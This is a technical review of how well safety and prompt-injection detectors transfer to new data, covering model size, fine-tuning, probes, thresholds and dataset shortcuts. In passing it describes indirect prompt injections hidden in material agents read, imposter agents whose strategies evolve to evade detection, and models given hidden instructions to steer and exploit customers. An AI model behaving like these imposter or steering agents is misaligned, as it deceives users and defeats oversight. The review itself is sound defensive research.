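The detectors were trained on part of a synthetic dataset of 5,441 prompts. Most prompts contain a task and a quoted document, with an extra instruction inside the quotation or after it. The label depends on the instruction's purpose, not its position, and a rule based on position alone is right only 54.4% of the time. Akhi kept three kinds of attack out of the 4,212 training prompts: encoded text, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages. Always answering "malicious" would score 66.0% on the test set.

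| DeBERTaV3 size | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Extra small | All | 80.4 ± 10.2 |
| Small | All | 73.2 ± 10.9 |
| Base | All | 75.5 ± 3.3 |
| Base | Half | 72.0 ± 2.3 |
| Base | A quarter | 76.2 ± 2.1 |

The smallest model has the highest average, but scores spread over ten points across three seeds, so its lead is very weak evidence that it is better. The two smaller models also varied more than the base model, whereas with BERT the larger model was the unstable one. If the base model were overfitting for lack of data, it should have done worse with a quarter of the prompts, but it didn't.

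Training data mattered much more. ProtectAI's published detector, built on the same DeBERTaV3-base but trained on other examples, scored 93.6% on this test. When Akhi split the training prompts at random instead of by attack type, accuracy was 100%, partly because 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test made up of the remaining attacks of those types and the harmless prompts. But accuracy fell from 92.0% to 9.3% on a new set of encoded prompts with harmless instructions. The classifier had overfit by learning to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack, because its training data contained no harmless encoded text. The obvious remedy is to add harmless encoded examples, and the size comparison gives no evidence that a smaller model would have avoided the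 problem.

Two runs with the same score can also make different errors. If two detectors each catch 80 of 100 harmful texts, the number that both catch can range from 60 to 80. Du and Nguyen therefore recommend measuring how often runs disagree on individual texts as well as how much their scores vary. Choosing the best of many seeds does not solve the problem when the validation set is small. Zhang and colleagues found that expected test performance eventually declined as they tried more seeds, because the selection overfitted the validation data, and they suggest trying five or ten.

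A different training sample can change the result as much as a different seed. Tunstall and colleagues compared SetFit with RoBERTa-large on the emotion task, using ten training samples with 64 examples per class. The standard deviation of scores across the samples was 17.2 points for RoBERTa and 1.3 for SetFit. Nine runs scoring about 70 and one failed run would produce a spread like RoBERTa's, so some of SetFit's lead may reflect failed optimization in the larger model.

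### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

A fine-tuned model can train successfully and still do worse than a probe on unfamiliar data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explain this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), using a simplified network with one layer of features followed by an output layer (the head).

Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The backbone computes one feature, B₁x₁ + B₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by *v*. Pretraining has set B₁ and B₂ to 1, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the model needs only *v* = 2, with no change to the feature. But x₂ is zero in every training example.

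Fine-tuning usually starts with an untrained head, here *v* = 0, and changes *v* and B₁ together until their product is 2. It doesn't change B₂, because x₂ is zero in every training example. With very small steps, training keeps v² − B₁² constant, so it ends at *v* = 1.25 and B₁ = 1.60.

| Method | v | B₁ | B₂ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
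| Fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The correct output is 2 for both inputs. All three methods fit the training data, but ordinary fine-tuning gets the unfamiliar input wrong because it adjusts the head to a feature that has changed in only one direction. Training the head first removes the error while the backbone is still fixed, which leaves none for fine-tuning to correct. In a detector, x₁ could stand for the kinds of attack in the training set and x₂ for a kind not in it.

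Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on image classification. Each test included data unlike the training data, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches. These are the average accuracies.

| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning still did worse than the probe when it was stopped early, reaching 61.3% against the probe's 67.1%, even though Kumar and colleagues used the unfamiliar data to choose the stopping point. The probe's advantage depended on good pretrained features and on test images that differed greatly from the training images. If either was missing, fine-tuning could do better. If larger backbones have better features, distorting those features could do more harm, but the experiments did not test this. The training sets had at least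 20,000 images, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a few hundred texts.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used this remedy in *Safety Pretraining*, where they built classifiers on text embedding models to filter harmful web pages out of pretraining data. For the larger embedding models, they trained only the head for one pass, then the whole model for five passes at a thousandth of the learning rate. The larger models generally had higher F1 scores, but the smaller ones went through ordinary fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training method. The paper doesn't report results for the larger models without the head-only pass.

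### When the threshold causes the difference

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of encoder sizes on safety data. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned the 150-million- and 400-million-parameter encoders from the Ettin suite to judge whether a chatbot's answer to a question is harmful. For the training data, sixteen chatbots answered 9,968 prompts under several attack techniques, which gave 563,216 question-and-answer pairs, and seven automated judges voted on the label for each. They kept all answers to the same question in the same data split, so that a classifier couldn't score well by remembering questions.

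The test used 42,899 answers from four newer chatbots to prompts from two other benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. Each encoder kept the threshold that had worked best on validation data from the training sources.

| Measure | 150M | 400M |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.939 | 0.929 |
| F1 | 0.547 | 0.449 |
| Precision | 0.519 | 0.304 |
| Share of harmful cases missed | 42.2% | 14.6% |
| Share of all cases flagged | 4.8% | 13.4% |

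The larger and smaller encoders rank the answers almost equally well, although the larger one's F1 alone would suggest that it had overfitted. The larger one flags many more answers, with a false positive rate of about 9.8%, compared with 2.4% for the smaller one (both inferred from the reported figures). If the scores follow the bell curves from the previous section, a stricter threshold that lowered the larger encoder's rate to 2.4% would raise its F1 to about 0.53, close to the smaller one's. A service that mainly wants to avoid missing harm might prefer the larger encoder at its current threshold.

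The threshold may not fully explain the difference between the two encoders. Decomposition attacks split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of harmful cases in these attacks, its worst result among the four attack techniques, while the larger encoder missed only 11.6%, its best. A lower threshold should reduce misses for every technique, but it wouldn't normally reverse their order. This could still be a chance difference between two models, since no repeated training runs were reported.

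The larger encoder also scored higher on the part of the test data where the judges largely agreed. The paper's main text gives F1 scores of 0.800 for the smaller encoder and 0.894 for the larger. The appendix gives 0.800 and 0.851 for one pair of versions and 0.853 and 0.900 for another. The main text's figure for the larger encoder matches neither figure in the appendix, but the larger encoder scores higher in all three comparisons. This subset leaves out the disputed answers, so the scores are higher than a detector would achieve in use.

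The test labels are a more serious problem. Jeon and colleagues state that they took the labels from the two benchmarks, which label the prompts, and did not label the answers. A chatbot's polite refusal of a harmful request would therefore count as harmful. Yet the reported rates imply that only about 5% of the test cases counted as harmful, which is surprisingly low for benchmarks made up mostly of harmful requests, so it is unclear what the scores measure. The training labels are unreliable too, since the seven judges had a kappa of only 0.23. The experiment also used hundreds of thousands of training rows, so it gives little evidence of how either encoder would do with a few hundred.

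The same threshold can produce different false positive rates in different models, so using one threshold for all of them doesn't make a comparison fairer. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares small safety classifiers, including encoders of 22 and 66 million parameters, at a fixed threshold of 0.5 so that readers can compare any two scores directly. Reporting AUC, or recall at the same false positive rate, would keep the effect of a badly placed threshold from being mistaken for an effect of model size.

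### Size comparisons with few labels

None of these studies compares encoders that differ only in size and are trained on a few hundred safety labels. The closest evidence comes from probes on frozen decoders. Tsatsos's probes, trained on at most 450 labelled prompts, showed no clear sign of overfitting on the larger models.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They trained probes to separate ordinary instructions from one collection of malicious prompts, then tested the probes on three unseen datasets: harmless instructions from Dolly and malicious prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows the share of each dataset that the probes flagged.

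| Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4B | 15.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 8B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 70B | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 72B | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

Probes on the larger Gemma and Llama models caught fewer malicious prompts without flagging fewer harmless ones. A shifted threshold alone can't explain this, because a stricter threshold would reduce both kinds of flags. These probes separated the unseen prompts less well, even though their accuracy on the training sources was near-perfect.

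The Qwen models don't follow the pattern, since the smallest one caught the fewest malicious prompts. All the probes did so badly that it is hard to draw conclusions about model size. For example, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model flagged a larger share of harmless instructions than of HarmBench prompts. The next section examines what such probes respond to instead of harm.

The best available figures for encoders with few labels come from SetFit's results on RAFT, which provides 50 labelled examples per task. The version with 355 million parameters averaged 71.3, and the version with 110 million averaged 66.9. Tunstall and colleagues built the larger version on a general-purpose sentence encoder and the smaller one on a paraphrase encoder, so pretraining data could account for some of the 4.4-point difference. But if larger encoders regularly overfitted samples of this size,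 we would expect the larger version to have scored lower.

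## What detectors read when the data change

The probes that missed most HarmBench prompts in the previous section were all at least 99% accurate on held-out prompts from their training sources. A probe can reach that accuracy by responding to harm or to one dataset's typical phrasing. Only a probe that responds to harm is likely to keep working on text from other sources.

### From high accuracy to a representation of harm

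Researchers often get from a high score to a conclusion about the backbone in three steps:

1. The probe is accurate on held-out examples.
2. The backbone's embeddings therefore separate harmful texts from harmless ones.
3. The backbone therefore represents harm, and the probe responds to that representation.

Held-out examples usually come from the same datasets as the training examples. If all the harmful texts come from one dataset and all the harmless texts from another, high accuracy shows only that the embeddings separate the two datasets, which may also differ in phrasing, length, topic or grammar. Even if the embeddings separate harmful from harmless texts in general, the probe may rely on another difference that happens to match the labels.

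A probe may do poorly on new data even if the backbone represents harm well. If phrasing and harm predict the training labels equally well, the probe may rely on phrasing.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful content and −1 for harmless content. The second is 3 for the phrasing of the malicious dataset and −3 for ordinary phrasing. The harmful training texts are at (1, 3) and the harmless ones at (−1, −3). The shortest weight vector that gives them scores of 1 and −1 is (0.1, 0.3).

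| Text | Embedding | Score with weights (0.1, 0.3) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful, malicious dataset's phrasing | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, ordinary phrasing | (−1, −3) | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful, ordinary phrasing | (1, −3) | −0.8 | 1 |
| Harmless, malicious dataset's phrasing | (−1, 3) | 0.8 | −1 |

The probe classifies the familiar combinations correctly and both unfamiliar ones incorrectly. If the developer adds harmless texts in the malicious dataset's phrasing to the training set, the only weights that fit are (1, 0), and the probe classifies all four combinations correctly. The embeddings are the same in both cases, but pretraining still matters because it determines how large their two numbers are. If the number for phrasing is larger than the number for harm, a regularized probe will rely mostly on phrasing unless the training data rule that out.

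### Probes on unseen datasets

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmless and one malicious dataset, using at most 500 prompts from each. They tested the probes on new data, with harmless prompts from Alpaca and malicious prompts from either BeaverTails, as in the previous section's table, or ForbiddenQuestions.

The ForbiddenQuestions probes did even worse than the BeaverTails ones. Across seven models, they were 98.8% to 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts, but they flagged at most 7.5% of HarmBench and 15.2% of AdvBench. For six of the seven models, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly instructions than of HarmBench.

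The choice of layer made little difference. After training on BeaverTails, middle-layer probes caught 32% to 46% of AdvBench, and last-layer probes caught 34% to 43%. Even first-layer probes, whose vectors reflect very little processing of the text, were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out prompts.

As a text-only baseline, Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which adds up how much more common each word or short phrase is in the malicious training prompts than in the harmless ones. Its accuracy on held-out prompts ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets. The held-out test therefore can't distinguish whether a probe detects harm or vocabulary. The probes may not have used the same cues as naive Bayes, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

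The probes may also have learned to flag questions, since the two malicious training sets consist mainly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this. It can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly contains many questions and the probes flagged relatively few of its prompts.

### Malicious phrasing without the harm

To test whether the probes relied on phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless prompts. The table shows the share of these harmless prompts that the probes flagged after training on Alpaca and the original malicious prompts.

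| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and paraphrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The paper reports accuracy. These figures are based on the assumption that flagging a cleaned prompt counts as an error, the only reading that fits the paper's explanation of the paraphrase results.

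Phrasing had a large effect. Content had some effect too, since the probes stopped flagging between 8% and 37% of prompts after cleaning, depending on the model and the dataset. For the cleaning, Wang and colleagues asked for replacements that looked or sounded similar, such as "book" for "bomb", so some cleaned prompts may be nonsense. They also report no results for harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way. If the probes still flagged those, that would show that the probes responded to content as well as phrasing.

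Alarming words caused errors too. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which include the Python question from pair A.

### The lead over text-only classifiers

XSTest is hard for word-count classifiers because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. Tsatsos trained probes and text-only classifiers on XSTest and tested them only on kinds of prompt left out of training. A classifier based on single words had an AUC of 0.679, and one based on prompt length alone had 0.508. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters and reached 0.728.

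Tsatsos then trained classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on 1,319 harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, 655 toxic OR-Bench prompts and 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.640 on the two OR-Bench sets. The last three columns show the share of each kind of prompt that the probe flagged at its default threshold.

| Base model | Lead on XSTest | OR-Bench AUC | Lead on OR-Bench | Toxic | Harmless but alarming | Ordinary |
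|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 81% | 29% | 0% |

On OR-Bench, the Llama probe barely outperforms character counts, while the probe on the largest Qwen model keeps its full lead over them. The backbone therefore provides some information beyond the wording, but how much depends on the model and the test.

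The choice of harmless prompts has an even larger effect on the score. When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with Alpaca instructions instead of harmless prompts that sound alarming, every probe had an AUC between 0.944 and 0.998. A paper that reported only the Alpaca comparison would make these probes look nearly perfect. They would raise few false alarms on ordinary instructions but would often flag legitimate questions about crime, weapons or medicine. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

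### Is the training data at fault?

Wang and colleagues trained on narrow data and kept the threshold fixed, so their results might reflect the training set or the threshold more than the backbone's representation.

The threshold explains only part of the failure. For Llama-3.1-8B, the BeaverTails probe flagged 29.0% of HarmBench and 14.0% of Dolly, while the ForbiddenQuestions probe flagged 7.5% and 5.8%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to AUCs of about 0.65 and 0.54. The second AUC is so close to chance that a better threshold would not make that probe a useful detector.

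There is stronger evidence that the training data caused the errors. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged many of XSTest's safe prompts, but Tsatsos's probes separated safe from unsafe XSTest prompts well, even for kinds of prompt they had not been trained on. Both studies included versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The information needed for pair A was therefore available in these models, but training on Alpaca instructions and malicious questions did not lead Wang and colleagues' probes to use it.

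*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used much broader training data, 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B vectors had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of misranked pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Among the other three main models, the largest gap between the two tests was 16.5 points.

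Most of these datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe that recognizes the dataset also knows the label. Fomin found that a classifier could name a prompt's source dataset from the model's vectors with 89% accuracy. To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight after leaving out dataset i:

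rⱼ = min over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A feature scores near 1 if it keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing, and near zero or below if its usefulness depends on one dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. However, reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify datasets did not close the gap. David and Fomin (2026) note in *Prompted to Discriminate* that the earlier study did not find that these shortcut features caused the gap.

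David and Fomin repeated the leave-one-out test on 13 benchmarks. Their Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUC of 0.81 on HarmBench, well above the 0.54 to 0.65 estimated for the probes trained on a single malicious dataset. The studies used different harmless prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that broader training data help considerably.

How a developer extracts the vector also affects detection. David and Fomin added a short instruction after each message, asking the model to begin its response by assigning the input to one of two classes, and used the vector at the end of that instruction. This raised the HarmBench AUC for Llama from 0.81 to 0.91. The average gain over nine datasets was 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen, whose score was already near the maximum. Calling the classes "A" and "B" worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign" for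 Llama and Gemma, so the gain seems to come from asking for a classification. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harm itself.

### Adding matched harmless examples

The most direct test of the training-data explanation is to change the training data and keep the backbone and the classifier the same. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) did this for indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. In the usual training data, the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations. A classifier that used none of the text, only seven facts about the conversation such as the step number and the length of the latest document, had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test.

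Kale and Vishwanath therefore added two kinds of harmless example. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A look-alike puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added attacks without that formatting. The table shows the median share of examples flagged across six models, all with the same kind of classifier. New applications did not appear in training, such as travel booking for a probe trained on banking and Slack.

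| Test text | Familiar applications, usual data | Familiar, matched data | New applications, usual data | New, matched data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean twin | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the matched data removed most false alarms with almost no increase in missed attacks. The results on instructions to people are good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the added examples, because no probe was trained on such texts. In new applications, the probes missed many more unformatted attacks, and the AUC for distinguishing real attacks from their clean twins rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, so part of the drop in false alarms there must come from lower scores overall.

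The matched data also cut a word-count classifier's false alarms on look-alikes in familiar applications from 81% to 4%. In new applications, with thresholds set on each application's own normal traffic, the classifier caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the probe caught 74%. With thresholds carried over from the training applications, the classifier caught 38% and the probe 82%. The backbone's main advantage in this test was that the probe's threshold still worked in new applications; it did not improve detection once the thresholds were reset.

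### Similarity to safe examples

A developer with plenty of harmless examples might try to avoid learning the habits of a malicious dataset by using no malicious examples at all. The detector would average the embeddings of known safe texts and flag anything too far from that average. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested this on chatbot answers. If z is an answer's embedding, scaled to length 1, and μ_s is the average safe embedding, the score is

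f(z) = z · μ_s / ‖μ_s‖

With μ_u as the average unsafe embedding, safe answers outscore unsafe ones on average by

(‖μ_s‖² − μ_u · μ_s) / ‖μ_s‖

If a detector scores answers along the direction of μ_s, the mean representation of safe answers, the average safe score can be lower than the average unsafe score. For example, if μ_s is (0.6, 0) and the unsafe mean μ_u is (0.7, 0.3), the average scores are 0.6 for safe answers and 0.7 for unsafe ones, so unsafe answers look safer. Safe examples alone cannot reveal this problem, because it depends on where the unsafe answers lie. Scoring along the difference μ_s − μ_u, here (−0.1, −0.3), gives averages of −0.06 for safe answers and −0.16 for unsafe ones. The gap between the averages along this direction equals the squared length of the difference, so it cannot be negative.

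Kadadekar compared the two scores on four frozen backbones. On BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, which have human labels, similarity to the safe average had an AUC of 0.457 to 0.545, while the difference direction reached 0.588 to 0.738. On Aegis 2.0 answers labelled by language models, the similarity score tended to rank unsafe answers as safer than safe ones, with an AUC of 0.358 to 0.405. A classifier based on twelve style features, such as length and punctuation, beat the similarity score in every case. These results apply only to cosine similarity with a single average, not to methods that model how safe texts spread around that average.

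An unlabelled sample can replace the unsafe examples only if it contains enough unsafe text. If a share π of the sample is unsafe and the rest resembles the safe examples, the difference between the safe average and the sample's average is π(μ_s − μ_u), where μ_s and μ_u are the averages for safe and unsafe text. At 5% unsafe, this difference is a twentieth of its full size, and other small differences between the samples can obscure it. The AUC at that share fell to between 0.460 and 0.563. With 80 to 634 labelled unsafe answers, it was 0.571 to 0.791, depending on the dataset and the backbone.

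The human-labelled tests compared safe and unsafe answers to the same questions, so that a detector could not succeed by using the question alone. On the full PKU-SafeRLHF data, a classifier that used only the question predicted the answer's safety with an AUC of 0.741 to 0.831. With matched questions, its AUC fell to exactly 0.5, which is chance.

Two of the four backbones are contrastively trained sentence encoders, MiniLM and MPNet. The other two are instruction-tuned Qwen models with averaged token vectors. The table shows AUC for the difference direction, with the training data before the arrow and the test data after it.

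| Backbone | PKU → PKU | BeaverTails → PKU | BeaverTails → Aegis | PKU → Aegis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniLM | 0.668 | 0.648 | 0.628 | 0.585 |
| MPNet | 0.690 | 0.657 | 0.682 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.716 | 0.690 | 0.577 | 0.551 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.738 | 0.698 | 0.559 | 0.548 |

With either of these training sets, the Qwen models do better on PKU-SafeRLHF and the sentence encoders do better on Aegis, so using only one test set could support either ranking. The pattern is weaker after training on Aegis, when MPNet and the larger Qwen model both score 0.579 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The sentence encoders may do better on Aegis because its test set does not match questions across labels, so topic helps predict the label, and contrastive training favors topic. We can't confirm this from the table because the backbones also differ in size and architecture.

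### When the wording evolves

People can change their wording to evade a detector. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, studied this with four AI agents that discuss which chess move to play. In some games one agent is an imposter that argues for a weak move. The imposters' strategies evolved over four generations to do more damage and avoid detection. Prompts for the later generations banned phrases that had given earlier imposters away, and the last generation also received honest messages to imitate.

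Two of the detectors in the table applied logistic regression to an agent's message to the group. One represented the message as counts of word pairs, and the other as an embedding from BGE-small, a frozen sentence encoder with 33 million parameters. The remaining two detectors are fine-tuned decoders, which also received the agents' earlier analyses. The scores are F1 for the imposter class.

| Detector | Familiar generations | Trained on early, tested on later generations |
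|---|---:|---:|
| Word-pair counts | 0.993 | 0.411 |
| Frozen BGE-small | 0.814 | 0.494 |
| LFM 1.2B, fine-tuned | 0.938 | 0.508 |
| SmolLM3 3B, fine-tuned | 0.941 | 0.612 |

The word-count detector scored 0.18 higher than the frozen encoder on familiar generations but 0.08 lower on later ones. Anyone who used familiar data to choose between them would have picked the detector that did worse against new strategies. The near-perfect score on familiar data may partly reflect the experiment's design, because the later imposters also had to use phrases from a fixed list.

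The encoder performed better, but still not well. About 24% of the later test messages came from imposters, so flagging every message would give an F1 of 0.39. Adding the other agents' analyses to the encoder's input raised its score only to 0.499.

Le Mercier and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model to adapt its classification layers to a new strategy from 20 labelled messages. This adaptation raised F1 by an average of 0.193, compared with 0.025 for the ordinary fine-tuned version and no gain for the frozen encoder. In a test with 75 honest messages for every imposter message, the same adaptation lowered F1 by 0.134 because it caused too many false alarms. To reduce these, the team would have had to reset the threshold for the lower share of imposters.

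### Controls for a claim of transfer

Before claiming that a detector responds to harm and will therefore work on new data, researchers need tests that could show it responding to something else.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A word-count classifier with the same training and test data | Vocabulary is enough |
| A classifier that uses only lengths, positions and similar facts | The labels follow from how someone assembled the dataset |
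| For a detector of unsafe answers, a classifier that uses only the question | The question gives away the label |
| Leaving each source out of training in turn | The detector recognizes datasets |
| Harmless texts with the phrasing, topic and format of harmful ones | The detector flags anything that resembles an attack |
| Harmful texts reworded in ordinary language | The detector misses harm without the usual phrasing |

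Matched texts are useful for both training and testing, but the test needs different ones from those used in training. Kramár and colleagues gave their cyberattack probes harmless questions about past security breaches, requests to review code for vulnerabilities, and long conversations that resemble the build-up to an attack but never become malicious. All their test sets differ from the training data in some way.

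Developers should test a detector's threshold separately from its scores. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines whether a probe's scores and the threshold set on its original data both carry over to texts that differ in harmfulness but match in other respects. To check the threshold, developers should report false positives and misses at a value chosen without the test labels, such as one that flags 1% of harmless messages from the new source.

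To compare pretraining objectives, an experimenter would run every backbone through the same controls and measure how much each outperforms the word-count classifier on the sources left out of training. Small test sets can hide real differences. With 100 matched harmless texts, a measured false positive rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so backbones measured at 10% and 14% could easily have the same true rate.

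## Manipulation in conversation

Most tests so far use requests to chatbots, and the harm is usually explicit in a harmful request. Someone who wants instructions for a bomb has to mention the bomb, so even a detector that responds mainly to topic can catch many such requests. But manipulation can occur in a conversation about any topic, such as money, holidays or who does the dishes. Whether a line is manipulative depends on the relationship, what the speaker wants and what came earlier in the conversation.

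### What a representation must keep

A suitable representation must separate "If you loved me, you would stay" from the polite request in pair B and group it with the complaint about money in pair C. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of appeals to guilt covers both lines of pair C because it includes making someone feel bad for not doing something.

Even a representation that handles both pairs can fail without context. A partner who says "After all I've paid for, you owe me this" may be using guilt, but a customer could say the same words to a builder who took the money and never finished the roof. The line by itself has the same embedding in both cases, so a classifier gives it the same score. The detector needs the surrounding conversation, and the backbone must encode who said what to whom. No single message has to look harmful, as in the decomposition attacks that Jeon and colleagues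 tested.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much context can matter by having 15 language models play customer service assistants. In most conversations, the assistant had hidden instructions from the company to steer the customer towards one option. Each customer either disclosed something, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or stated the opposite. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the disclosure as a reason or as pressure to take the company's option.

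One experiment replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, kept the reply, and had two language models relabel the conversation. On the 4,226 conversations whose replies changed label, a fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 encoder was 96.1% accurate when it saw both the customer's message and the reply. With the reply alone it scored 50%, as any detector would, because each reply appeared once with each label. The labelling models rated only 14.3% of the swapped conversations as natural, but the encoder's accuracy on those was still 93.7%.

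### The MentalManip dataset

Several later studies build on MentalManip, a 2024 collection of 4,000 film dialogues. Wang and colleagues built it from 220,579 exchanges in 617 film scripts, selecting candidates with a list of 175 phrases common in manipulative talk and with a BERT classifier. Manipulation is therefore far more common in the dataset than in ordinary speech.

Three annotators judged whether each dialogue contained manipulation. If it did, they also chose from 11 techniques, such as intimidation or playing the victim, and five vulnerabilities, such as low self-esteem. All three gave the same yes-or-no answer for 2,915 dialogues, which form the consensus subset. About 69% of these are manipulative, so a detector that flags every dialogue is about 69% accurate.

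The table shows the results on the consensus subset. The false positive rates are approximate and inferred from the reported scores.

| Detector | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag everything | 69% | 0.41 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted without examples | 65.7% | 0.629 | 68.2% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted with three examples | 72.4% | 0.683 | 79.2% | 44% |
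| Llama-2-13B, prompted without examples | 69.6% | 0.450 | 99.7% | 98% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 76.8% | 0.731 | 83.5% | 39% |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 76.6% | 0.700 | 90.4% | 55% |

The two fine-tuned models trained on about 1,750 dialogues and were almost equally accurate, although Llama-2-13B is about a hundred times larger than RoBERTa. RoBERTa missed fewer manipulative dialogues but raised more false alarms, which could be due to a difference in threshold. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, both models have an AUC of about 0.8. The models differ in objective, architecture, size and training data, so their similar accuracy doesn't show whether word prediction or instruction tuning transfers better. None of these detectors would be usable where manipulation is rare. If 10 of 1,000 conversations were manipulative, RoBERTa would catch nine and falsely flag more than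 500.

### Transfer from related datasets

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on seven existing datasets about mental health and toxic language, then tested it on MentalManip without further training.

| Training data | Subject | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dreaddit | Stress | 0.208 | 0.864 | 43.5% |
| DetexD | Delicate topics | 0.215 | 0.803 | 42.7% |
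| ToxiChat | Offensive replies | 0.333 | 0.791 | 48.3% |
| MDRDC | Malevolent dialogue | 0.749 | 0.743 | 65.1% |
| SDCNL | Depression and suicide | 0.822 | 0.684 | 61.9% |
| ToxiGen | Hate speech | 0.864 | 0.717 | 67.4% |
| Fox News | Hate speech | 0.000 | 0.000 | 31.2% |
| MentalManip | Manipulation | 0.904 | 0.786 | 76.6% |

None of the seven classifiers reaches the 69% that flagging everything would score. The DetexD version missed nearly four in five manipulative dialogues, partly because its threshold was badly placed, since it also flagged only about a tenth of the harmless ones. By the same bell-curve estimate, its AUC is about 0.6. The estimates for the other classifiers that flagged anything range from about 0.5 to 0.7, so most of the datasets provided a little useful signal, but much less than training on MentalManip itself.

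These results are weak evidence of what RoBERTa's pretraining left out. There is no reason to expect a classifier trained to find hate speech to respond to polite pressure, even if the backbone represents it well. The format also changed, from single posts in four of the datasets to dialogues averaging 6.5 utterances in MentalManip. Llama-2-13B flagged nearly everything both before and after fine-tuning on the same datasets.

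### Results since the first tests

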